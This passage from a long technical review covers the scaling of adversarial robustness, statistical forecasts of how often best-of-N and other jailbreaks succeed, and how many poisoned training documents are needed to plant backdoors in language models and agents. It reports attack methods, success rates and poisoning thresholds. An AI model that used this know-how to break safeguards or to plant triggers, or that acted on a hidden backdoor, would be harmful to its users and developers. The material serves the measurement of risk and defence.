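The transfer figures, from 5% to 98%, come from the toy network, but vision transformers trained from different starting points also developed similar overlaps, which would help explain why attacks transfer between them. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples but do not claim it is necessary.

### How many images count as a cat

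Salvatore and colleagues also use geometry, but they measure the network rather than the space of images. They consider all images that a network classifies as a cat with more than 90% confidence, including images that look like static to a person. If this set spreads through almost all of image space, any picture of a dog will be close to an image that the network classifies as a cat.

They measured the number of dimensions the set fills with the participation ratio,

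(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance in one direction. If a set varies equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. For real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class it was about 10, while for an ordinary network's set it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, gave similar results on larger images. Its set for a string of random letters filled as many dimensions as its set for "a photo of a bedroom".

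The theory predicts that more robust networks have sets with fewer dimensions, and that random images lie further from those sets. Both predictions held across 18 networks. Even the most robust networks had sets of about 250 dimensions, which is consistent with their still being fairly easy to fool. Most samples from the sets looked like noise, but a few from the most robust networks were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer.

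Part of the correlation between dimension and fragility may come from the sampling method. To sample a set, Salvatore and colleagues started with random noise and adjusted it until the network was 90% confident. If a network is easy to fool, the noise hardly has to change, so the samples stay as spread out as the noise and the measured dimension is high. The measured dimension is therefore partly a measure of fragility. The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which are typically only 60 to 70% confident about images they label correctly.

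Their mathematical model also predicts the direction of the effect correctly, but not its size. It treats the set as an ellipsoid and predicts that the squared distance to it falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set grows to fill every dimension. But an attacker who may change each colour value by 8/255 can cover a squared distance of only about 3.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a network can't become robust unless its sets shrink towards the human ones. They don't claim that a robust network will classify images as people do, and there is good evidence that it doesn't have to. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which two robust networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each network matched people's choices about half the time (48.6 to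 51.3%). The average had to be 50%, because each choice matched exactly one of the two networks, so the notable result is that no network did much better than the others. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that had played no part in creating the images. They matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Hoak, Li and McDaniel compared 144 models and found only a weak overall correlation between robustness and similarity to human vision.

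### Forecasting robustness from scale

Scaling laws don't explain adversarial examples, but they give numbers that people can check. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where L is the loss of an adversarially trained network, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of training images. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Other terms adjust B and E for the quality of the synthetic images. With perfect images, the formula puts E at 0.48 and predicts a loss of 0.53 after 10^25 operations, which is thousands of times more than their own best model used.

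This formula accurately predicted the loss of networks trained on images from two sources not used to fit it. It also implied that the previous record holder was too large for its training budget. A network with less than a third as many parameters, trained on the same budget, had about one percentage point higher accuracy under attack.

The forecast that accuracy will level off near 90% is less certain, because it extrapolates far beyond the data. Bartoldson and colleagues supported it with their small human study, in which three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to label the 2,629 images that had fooled the best model. They judged 727 of these invalid because the original label no longer fit the image. Without the invalid images, the model's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human score from 90.46% to 96.46%. The gap between them stays at about 17 points, so invalid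 images may explain the ceiling but not why networks are so far below it. The human scores assume that people would correctly label every image the model got right.

The best model in Bunzel's analysis scores only about 1.5 points higher than theirs. This fits the forecast of slow progress but supports it only weakly, because researchers may have moved on to other problems.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a preregistered study of text classifiers, measured how much adversarial training is needed to reduce attack success to 10%. In its spam-filter case study, the number of training examples needed fell as N^(−0.42), where N is network size. A network ten times larger therefore needed about 60% fewer examples, but each round of its training used more computation. When the researchers trained with a weaker attack, no network reached the target, so a scaling law that favors the defender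 still depends on the attack used in training.

### What the theories rule out

The table gives one result that each theory forbids.

| Theory | A result it rules out | Has anyone observed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict local linearity | Attacks with many steps beat attacks with one | Yes |
| High-dimensional geometry | An accurate classifier resists large changes to evenly spread data | No, but photographs are not evenly spread |
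| Extra data (Schmidt) | A learner becomes robust from a few examples of the idealised problem | No, a theorem forbids it |
| Parameters (Bubeck and Sellke) | A small, smooth network fits noisy labels perfectly | No, a theorem forbids it if its assumptions hold |
| Invisible features as the only cause | Adversarial examples that teach a new network nothing | Yes |
| Superposition as the only cause | Attacks succeed when no features overlap | Not in toy networks, and nobody can yet check in real ones |
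| Large concept sets | A robust network whose sets fill nearly all dimensions | Not among 18 networks |
| Scaling law | Accuracy far above 90% with the training methods of 2024 | No |

Most of these theories are compatible because they describe different parts of the same process. The training data may contain useful patterns that people can't see. A network may store those patterns in superposition, packing them into too few dimensions to keep them separate, and its nearly linear response may let an attacker add up many small overlaps. Stevinson and colleagues present superposition as a refinement of the linear explanation, and Gorton and Lewis argue that it can also account for the relabelling experiment. Superposition could also explain why some adversarial examples transfer and others look like bugs, since many networks would share the overlaps that come from the data but not the accidental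 ones.

The theories disagree mainly when one claims to be the only cause. The success of the relabelling experiment is evidence that adversarial examples are not purely accidents of one network's weights. Nakkiran's counterexamples show that invisible features do not cause all of them. The number of dimensions in an image cannot be the whole explanation either, because adversarial training raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0% to 75%.

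Because these theories are compatible, several causes may operate at once. Predicting a network's accuracy under attack would then require knowing how much each one contributes, which nobody has measured in a real network. Only the scaling law predicts that accuracy before the network is trained, and it can because Bartoldson and colleagues had already trained and attacked more than 200 combinations of similar networks and datasets.

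## Forecasting how often jailbreaks succeed

Bartoldson and colleagues had many similar image classifiers to learn from, but a company about to release a language model usually has only one model to test. The company might try each of a few hundred forbidden requests 100 times, while an attacker with a script can try each one 10,000 times. Since 2024, several groups have tried to predict the success rate at the larger number of attempts from results at the smaller number, and have measured their forecasts' errors.

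### Asking again with random changes

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) studied a simple attack. A program takes a forbidden request, makes random changes such as switching some letters to capitals, and sends it to the model. It repeats this with new changes until the model gives a harmful answer or the program has made N attempts. The researchers tried 159 requests, with up to 10,000 attempts at each. When they sent each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet once, unchanged, it gave harmful answers to 0.6% of them. The attack succeeded on 41% of the requests within 100 attempts and on 78% within 10,000.

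If every request had the same chance of success per attempt, 41% after 100 attempts would imply practically 100% after 10,000. Hughes and colleagues found a much slower rise, which roughly followed

−log S = a · N^(−b),

where S is the share of requests broken within N attempts. This is a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in N multiplies the left side by the same factor. For Sonnet, the two figures above give a factor of about 0.53. The formula then puts success at about 62% after 1,000 attempts and 88% after 100,000.

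When fitted to the first 1,000 attempts, the law predicted the success rate at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Predictions for 7,200 attempts were off by 6.3 points for the image version of the attack and 2.5 points for the speech version. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break.

Repeating an attack helps only if the attempts differ. If a model always gives the same answer to the same text, sending that text a thousand times is no better than sending it once. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers report how many distinct responses their attempts produced. On three leading models, Hughes and colleagues succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests with 500 randomly varied attempts as with 500 repeats of the original wording.

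### Why easy and hard requests give a power law

Suppose an attacker repeatedly tries three requests, which succeed with probability 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 per attempt. The table gives the chance that each request has not yet succeeded.

| Attempts | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 75% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 37% | 90% | 42% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 37% | 12% |

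The easy request soon succeeds, and most later attempts are on requests that rarely do. If all three had the average 3.7% chance of success per attempt, only about 2% of attacks would still be failing after 100 attempts, instead of 42%. With many requests of every difficulty, the failure rate declines smoothly and can look like a power law.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this idea into a forecasting method. They assume that the chance of success per attempt, p, varies between requests according to a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). An attacker fails N times on one request with probability (1 − p)^N. Averaged over the distribution, the failure rate is

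F(N) = B(a, b + N) / B(a, b),

where B is the beta function, which any statistics program can compute.

If a = 0.5 and b = 9.5, the average chance of success per attempt is 5%. After 100 attempts, the formula gives a failure rate of 29%, so the attacker has succeeded on about 71% of requests. If every request had the same 5% chance, the attacker would have succeeded on 99.4%. The failure rate then falls to 9.6% after 1,000 attempts and 3.0% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts divides it by roughly 3.2, or 10^0.5, because for large N the failure rate is nearly proportional to N^(−a). The attacker therefore progresses more slowly when a is small, because many requests have a chance of success close to zero.

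This also explains Hughes and colleagues' law. When S is close to 1, −log S is almost equal to the failure rate, so the two formulas agree, and b in their law corresponds to a in the Beta model.

Feng and colleagues prefer to forecast the failure rate at N attempts by multiplying the rate measured at n attempts by (n/N)^a. They tested this on twelve combinations of three kinds of attack, two models and two automated judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted success at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 points. Forecasts that applied the simple formula to each request's own measured success rate were off by 12.04 points, because when all 100 attempts at a request fail, its measured rate is zero and the formula predicts that every later attempt will fail too.

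The method can also predict how many attempts an attacker would need to reach a given success rate. In three cases, Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to predict how many it would take to break 95% of requests. They predicted 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

A test with a single attempt per request can even rank attacks in the wrong order. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that adds specially written endings to requests succeeded more often on the first attempt than one that changes requests at random, but the random changes were ahead by the 15th. By one judge's count, after 1,000 attempts the random changes had worked on 93% of requests and the special endings on 75%.

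### The worst question among many

Developers also need to know how a model will respond to questions that are not in any test set. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated, for each of a few hundred test questions, the probability p that the model gives a particular harmful answer. They used these estimates to try to predict the highest p among tens of thousands of questions. Even a question that the model almost always refuses has some small p, so a test that produces no harmful answers can still be informative.

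Jones and colleagues base their forecast on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate rare floods from short records. They convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. They then fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high. Extending the line gives the likely top score in a larger set of questions. Under this forecast, −log p for the worst question shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold.

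For example, suppose that −log p (using natural logarithms) is 10 for the worst of 100 questions and 8 for the worst of 1,000, which are chances of 0.005% and 0.03%. The factor is 0.8 for each tenfold increase in questions, so −log p should be 6.4 for the worst of 10,000 questions, a chance of about 0.17%, and the worst of 100,000 should have a chance of about 0.6%.

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to predict how likely the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 questions was to succeed. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 questions to forecast for 90,000. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been much larger. A rival method, which fitted a bell curve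 to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for Jones and colleagues' method.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence because that is quick to compute, but a model can give the same instructions in other words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. Their forecasts of whether the worst question would succeed in more than half of attempts were correct 75% of the time.

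Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the chance of any harmful answer by sampling from an unsafe copy of the model, which they make by adjusting the model's internal activity. They weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the copy. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 answers from the copy are harmful, and that the original was 2,000 times less likely than the copy to give each of them. The estimate for the original is then 200/1,000 × 1/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling 1,000 answers from the original would probably produce no harmful ones. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original directly, but it requires access to the model's weights.

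Angell and colleagues also asked models 313 harmful questions 10,000 times each, without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B answered each question once with their most likely words, both gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions, so they would have looked equally safe in a short test. Over 10,000 samples per question, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the questions and Qwen to 63.9%.

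Harmless-looking changes in wording had a large effect on the chance of a harmful answer. Another model reworded each question 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. For one question to Llama-3.1-8B, the chance rose from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700. A probability measured for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk when another user words the same question differently.

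Angell and colleagues could still predict the worst risk across a set of reworded questions. They used 30% of 7,725 wordings to forecast the other 70% accurately. Their task was easier than Jones and colleagues' because the set they forecast was only a little over twice as large as the set they used. The split was also random, so different wordings of one question probably ended up in both sets.

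### Biroli's barriers

Feng and colleagues chose the Beta distribution mainly because it is convenient, although it fitted their data well. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, proposes a model with a physical mechanism behind it. In chemistry, molecules must get over an energy barrier before they react. The chance of crossing falls exponentially with the height of the barrier, and heat makes crossing easier. Biroli treats a harmful answer as lying beyond a barrier of this kind, with probability

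p = e^(−α − η/T),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The first part, α, belongs to the request and stays the same however the attacker varies it. The second part, η, is different for each random variation. It follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/β, so a request with a large β has many variations that get through easily. T is the model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks words.

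Requests differ in both α and β. Biroli assumes that α and log β each follow a bell curve, which gives the model five parameters: the mean and spread of α, the mean and spread of log β, and the correlation between the two. With these, the model predicts the success rate for any number of variations N and answers per variation M.

At T = 1, averaging over variations gives a success rate per attempt of e^(−α) × β/(1 + β). For a typical request to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, α is 1.81 and log β is −0.90. The first factor is 0.164 and the second is 0.289, so about 4.7% of attempts succeed. The last column of the table gives the result of this calculation for all five models.

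| Model | Mean of α | Spread of α | Mean of log β | Spread of log β | Correlation | Typical success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 0.56 | 0.25 | 2.03 | 0.84 | −0.33 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2.14 | 1.29 | −2.09 | 1.11 | −0.22 | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1.81 | 0.63 | −0.90 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 0.72 | −1.97 | 1.76 | −0.52 | 7.7% |
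| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2.68 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.36 | −0.46 | 4.9% |

The first two rows compare one model before and after the training that teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. That training raised both barriers. Gemma relies mostly on the fixed barrier and Llama mostly on the one that changes with each variation. Biroli's main attack added random noise to the numbers that represent each word inside the model. The last column can't be read as a safety ranking because Biroli set the amount of noise for each model so that a few percent of attempts would succeed, although the two 7B Qwen models got the same amount.

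Biroli fitted the parameters to attacks with up to 100 variations and predicted the result of a separate attack with 10,000. This test covered only the two Qwen Instruct models, on 400 requests. The predicted share of unbroken requests was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for Feng and colleagues' Beta model. Biroli's model was also more accurate under a stricter judge and when only answers that both judges rated harmful were counted.

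Forecasting saved no effort in this comparison, because Biroli sampled 300 answers for each of the 100 variations, or 30,000 per request, to predict an attack that needed only 10,000. The gap between the models also looks larger on this scale than in the percentage points Feng and colleagues used. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, a forecast of 0.2% is wrong by a factor of two but by only 0.1 percentage points.

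Biroli's main theoretical claim is that success does not follow a power law, which would have a constant exponent. In Biroli's model, the exponent keeps growing as attempts increase, because a bell curve of barriers contains fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution does. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the measured exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000. Ten times as many attempts would cut failures about 2-fold at the first exponent and almost 8-fold at the second.

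Earlier results fit this claim. Fitting a constant exponent to a small test will underestimate a patient attacker's success rate, and Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low for the models that were easiest to jailbreak. Feng and colleagues' forecasts were too low in nine of their twelve combinations and too high in two.

Some evidence also supports the mechanism. Biroli found that the internal activity of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, measured before it wrote a word, partly predicted which variations would succeed. Small changes to the noise, chosen to lower the predicted barrier, raised the success rate from 5.6% to 16.4%. The opposite changes lowered it to 2.2%, and random changes of the same size had almost no effect. The barrier model also predicted how success would change at four other temperatures, with errors about four to seven times smaller than those of a version in which temperature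 affected both barriers.

### Does failure start to fall exponentially?

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, also borrow from physics but reach a different conclusion. They picture a model's possible answers as a landscape with many valleys, some of them unsafe. An attack tilts the landscape towards the unsafe valleys. Their formula for the failure rate after k samples is

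C · k^(−ν) · e^(−μk),

where e^(−μ) is the highest chance of a safe answer that any request can have. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the power law is left. But suppose a strong attack makes even the safest request fail 1% of the time. Then μ is about 0.01, and after 1,000 samples the exponential factor alone is 0.00004.

Halder and colleagues found the power law when they sent harmful requests with no attack. When they added text that a search program had written to defeat the safety training, failures on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell much faster than a power law. A stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to the power law even under attack. If they are right, a defender can't safely extend a power law from a small test, because results under a strong enough attack will eventually stop following it.

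Biroli thinks that such a crossover may come from testing too few requests. In the earlier example with three requests, the average chance that every attempt fails drops from 42% after 100 attempts to 12% after 1,000, and then to 0.0015% after 10,000. By then the average depends almost entirely on the hardest request, and for any single request the chance that every attempt fails always falls exponentially. With a thousand times as many requests, there would probably be harder ones to keep the average up. Biroli checked this by drawing random subsets of the 400 requests, and the exponential fall did begin later in larger subsets.

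An unreliable judge could produce the same curve. If a judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless answers, no request can have a measured success rate below 0.1%, and μ can't be zero. The looser of the two judges set such a floor in Biroli's data. A human reviewer checked 97 answers that only this judge had flagged on the 20 hardest requests and found two harmful.

Neither point refutes Halder and colleagues, because Biroli varied requests at random and did not use the optimised text that produced their crossover. Repeating their strong attack on larger and larger sets of requests could show whether the attack or the small set causes the crossover. It should stay at roughly the same number of samples if the attack is the cause, but keep moving to larger numbers of samples as the set grows if the small set is.

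### The attacker's ability

All these curves describe one attacker. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov et al., 2025) examines how success changes with the attacker. Language models tried to talk other models into breaking their rules, in more than 500 pairings of attacker and target. Success depended on the gap between the two models' general capability, rising along an S-shaped curve from low when the attacker was much less capable than the target to high when it was much more capable.

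If the curve holds, people will find it harder and harder to jailbreak new models by persuasion, because models are improving while human ability changes slowly. The curve also implies that an existing model becomes less safe, even if it doesn't change, as better attacking models become available.

The gap alone can't determine how often attacks succeed. Some early Llama models did not fit the curve, and Panfilov and colleagues found that stronger attack methods shift it. In Kurakin and colleagues' prompt-injection tests, two models attacked copies of themselves, so the gap was zero for both. Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in 83% of scenarios within 150 attempts, and Gemini 4 Argon in 13%. A curve based only on the gap would predict the same rate for both. Prompt injection is a different attack from jailbreaking, but the result suggests that a forecaster also needs to know something about the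 target's safety training.

Model size alone is not a reliable guide to safety. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues, 2025) tested models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. Without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. Adversarial training helped, but at every size tested, an attacker gained more from extra computation than a defender did. The trends suggest that this advantage might eventually reverse in much larger models.

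### When a forecast stops applying

A forecast of jailbreak success predicts how often a judge will report success. Biroli had a human check 500 answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and found that only 14% of those the looser judge had flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for the stricter one. The human also found harm in 3 of 96 answers that neither judge had flagged. The barrier model extrapolated well with either judge, so a forecast that accurately predicts a judge's verdicts can still be badly wrong about harm.

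Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, there is a 63% chance that it will report at least one success after 1,000 attempts, even if the model never says anything harmful. Hughes and colleagues avoided much of this problem by checking every reported jailbreak by hand, but few teams could do that for millions of answers.

The curves also assume that the attacker keeps using the same method. When Hughes and colleagues varied each request at random, they needed 6,000 attempts per request to succeed on 74% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they combined the random changes with another known technique, they needed 274 attempts to reach the same rate on the same model. Even a perfectly fitted curve for the first attack would not have predicted the second number.

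Different methods may not follow the same type of curve. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, measured four kinds of attack by how much computation they used. They fitted a curve that rises quickly and then levels off, whereas the Beta model eventually reaches 100%. Attacks that rewrote the prompt were more efficient than those that searched mathematically for the best text.

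More computation may also improve an attack very little. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) included an attack called TAP, which revises its prompt step by step. About half of its successes against Claude Fable 5 came at the first step, and few came after the third. Against Fable 5.1, the newest model in the study, the most effective attack was the one that used the least computation, and it makes no revisions. Measuring how TAP improves with each step would have revealed almost nothing about that attack.

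## Predicting how much poisoned data an attacker needs

Forecasting data poisoning requires knowing how many training examples the attacker must tamper with. Until 2025, researchers usually gave this number as a percentage of the training data. In 2024, for example, Yiming Zhang and colleagues studied an attacker who controlled 0.1% of a language model's pretraining data, the huge collection of mostly web text from which a model first learns to write.

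If an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, larger models should be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. A common rule is to use 20 tokens (words or parts of words) for each parameter, so a model with 600 million parameters needs 12 billion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion. If each poisoned document has 1,680 tokens, poisoning 0.1% of the data takes about 7,000 documents for the smaller model and 155,000 for the larger one.

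### 250 documents at every size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and their training data grew. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. Each document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it.

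The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. Souly and colleagues measured its effect by the rise in perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 meant noticeably garbled text, and with 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every size. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

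The required number of poisoned documents lay between 100 and 250 at every size, so it may not be exactly constant and could have grown up to 2.5-fold while the clean data grew about 22-fold. That rules out growth in proportion to the data, and even growth with its square root, which would have been 4.7-fold. If the number grows as a power of the amount of data, the exponent is at most about 0.3. With an exponent of 0.3, an attacker would need about 1,000 documents to poison a dataset of 26 trillion tokens, whereas 0.1% of it would be about 15 million documents. Extrapolating that far is risky, but the old assumption that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data is unlikely to be right for this attack.

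In a separate test, Souly and colleagues continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

### Fine-tuning and forgetting

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned ones needed. A formula fitted to the results puts the success rate at

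0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 80%, this gives about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and 34 when n is 100,000.

Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit about as well. They also taught GPT-3.5 to switch to German. Their formula for that experiment predicts 80% success at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, but the model needed between 50 and 90, possibly because the published constants were rounded too much.

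The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model, affected the number of poisoned examples needed much more than the amount of clean data did. When Souly and colleagues lowered it 16-fold for GPT-3.5, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. An outside attacker usually doesn't know the learning rate, and so would be unsure how many examples to plant even with a reliable law for the effect of dataset size.

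Later training can also weaken a backdoor. More pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been spread through the data. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples. Examples that contradicted the backdoor worked faster, and about 100 of them cut the success rate on GPT-3.5 to below 30%. The number of poisoned examples therefore helps predict whether a model learns a backdoor, but is much less useful for predicting whether the backdoor still works when the model is released.

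### Other behaviours need other numbers

Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues left open whether a more complicated one would need more poison. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor that makes an AI agent run an attacker's program on the user's computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to train the models into agents.

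Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens and gave the agent 32 attempts at each test prompt. Their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the program at least once on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, but on only 10.5% when it was a string of rare characters. They used 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, so some backdoors need more than 250 documents.

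Larger models were easier to poison. With the file path as the trigger, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 51.9% for one with 1.7 billion. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so this comparison isolates the effect of model size. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also found that, in fine-tuning, a model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples than one from the same family with 1.5 billion.

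*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) looked for a threshold by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times. The backdoor made an agent add a hidden malicious action to its normal work. The model never learned this reliably from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and it usually learned it from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. But this is weaker evidence than Souly and colleagues' result, because *SilentCall* varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, while they varied it a hundredfold.

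Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. Four runs with the same amounts of data ended with almost identical training losses, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. No formula based only on the amount of data could have predicted these results.

Clean data can even help the attacker, so a developer can't count on diluting the poison with it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found poisoned examples that failed to create a backdoor on their own but created a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task. The model can learn that the trigger matters only by comparing examples that contain it with clean ones that don't. Pallakonda and colleagues saw something similar. Of the models that learned the backdoor, 31 of 36 almost never misbehaved without the trigger when clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned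 ones, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model is still the largest in any of these pretraining experiments, and today's leading models are probably much larger.

### The strength of the trigger

Earlier theories did not predict a small, constant number of poisoned examples. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) reviews the older guarantees and finds that some become useless if the dataset grows while the number of poisoned examples stays fixed. Others hold for a constant number, but that number can be enormous. One result for linear classifiers needs at least on the order of (d + 1)/ε examples, where d is the number of input values and ε is the error rate the attacker will accept on triggered inputs. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 input values, so an error rate of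 1% would take about 300,000 poisoned examples, ignoring constant factors, which is six times the size of the training set. The paper's own theorems show that a single example can be enough for linear models and some simple neural networks.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) studies a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. The attacker takes a share π of one class, shifts those points a distance α in a chosen direction and gives them the wrong label. The shift is the trigger, and α is its strength. Seddik and Seddik calculate the budget curve, which gives the smallest α that achieves a given success rate at each π.

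If the neuron is linear, training on the poison gives it a weight in the trigger's direction that is proportional to πα. The trigger shifts an input by α in that direction, so it changes the neuron's output in proportion to πα². To keep this effect constant as π shrinks, the attacker has to increase α in proportion to π^(−1/2).

A neuron that can learn features has an extra term, which squares the input's position along a learned direction. Seddik and Seddik set that direction to the one that best detects the trigger. The weight on the squared term grows with πα² and multiplies another α², so the effect is proportional to πα⁴. As π shrinks, the required strength therefore grows only as π^(−1/4).

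If the clean data grows 20-fold while the number of poisoned examples stays fixed, π becomes 20 times smaller, and the trigger must be √20, or about 4.5, times stronger without feature learning and about 2.1 times stronger with it. The table applies their formulas to a problem on which the clean model is 93% accurate and the attacker wants to succeed 90% of the time. Trigger strength is measured in standard deviations of the clean data in the trigger's direction.

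| Poisoned share of the class | Strength without feature learning | Strength with feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6.0 |
| 0.05% | 112 | 12.6 |

### Does slow growth explain a constant number?

Seddik and Seddik's result doesn't closely match Souly and colleagues' finding, though they present it as the theoretical counterpart. Souly and colleagues did not strengthen the trigger as the data grew. In the one-neuron model, if the trigger stays the same, success depends only on the poisoned share, so 20 times more clean data requires 20 times more poison, as the old assumption held. Feature learning makes a small share less of an obstacle for the attacker, but the share still matters.

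Larger models might respond more strongly to the same trigger. If the response doubled between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, that would roughly offset the extra data. This can't explain the fine-tuning results, though, because Souly and colleagues used the same model and trigger throughout. The theory predicts that 100 times more data requires a trigger 3.2 times stronger or 100 times more poison, but the attack needed only a few extra poisoned examples.

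The theory can't predict how many poisoned examples an attacker needs because it assumes unlimited data and a neuron that has reached the exact minimum of its average loss. Under those assumptions, only the poisoned share of the data matters. In practice, developers often train a model on each document only once, in small steps. Each poisoned example then changes the model by an amount that depends on the learning rate and not directly on the size of the dataset. Clean examples that never contain the trigger may do little to reverse that change.

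This would explain why the number of poisoned examples matters, why a higher learning rate reduces the number needed and why contradictory examples remove a backdoor quickly. Souly and colleagues suggest a related idea, that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't yet give a formula that could have predicted the figure of 250.

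Seddik and Seddik's experiments also differ greatly from language model training. They poisoned between 1% and 36% of the training data, and even 1% is about 6,000 times the share used for Souly and colleagues' largest model. Their main tests on image collections used artificial points with the same averages and spread as the images. They did find that a weaker trigger was enough when a neural network could learn features, which supports the direction of the theory's prediction. But it is unclear what α would mean for text, where a trigger word is either present or absent.

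### When a stronger trigger backfires

A stronger trigger in the training data can also make an attack weaker. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, consider an attacker who can choose any strength during training but faces a limit afterwards, such as the size of a sticker on a stop sign. For a simple linear model, they proved that the weight the model gives to the trigger is approximately

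Aα / (B + Cα²),

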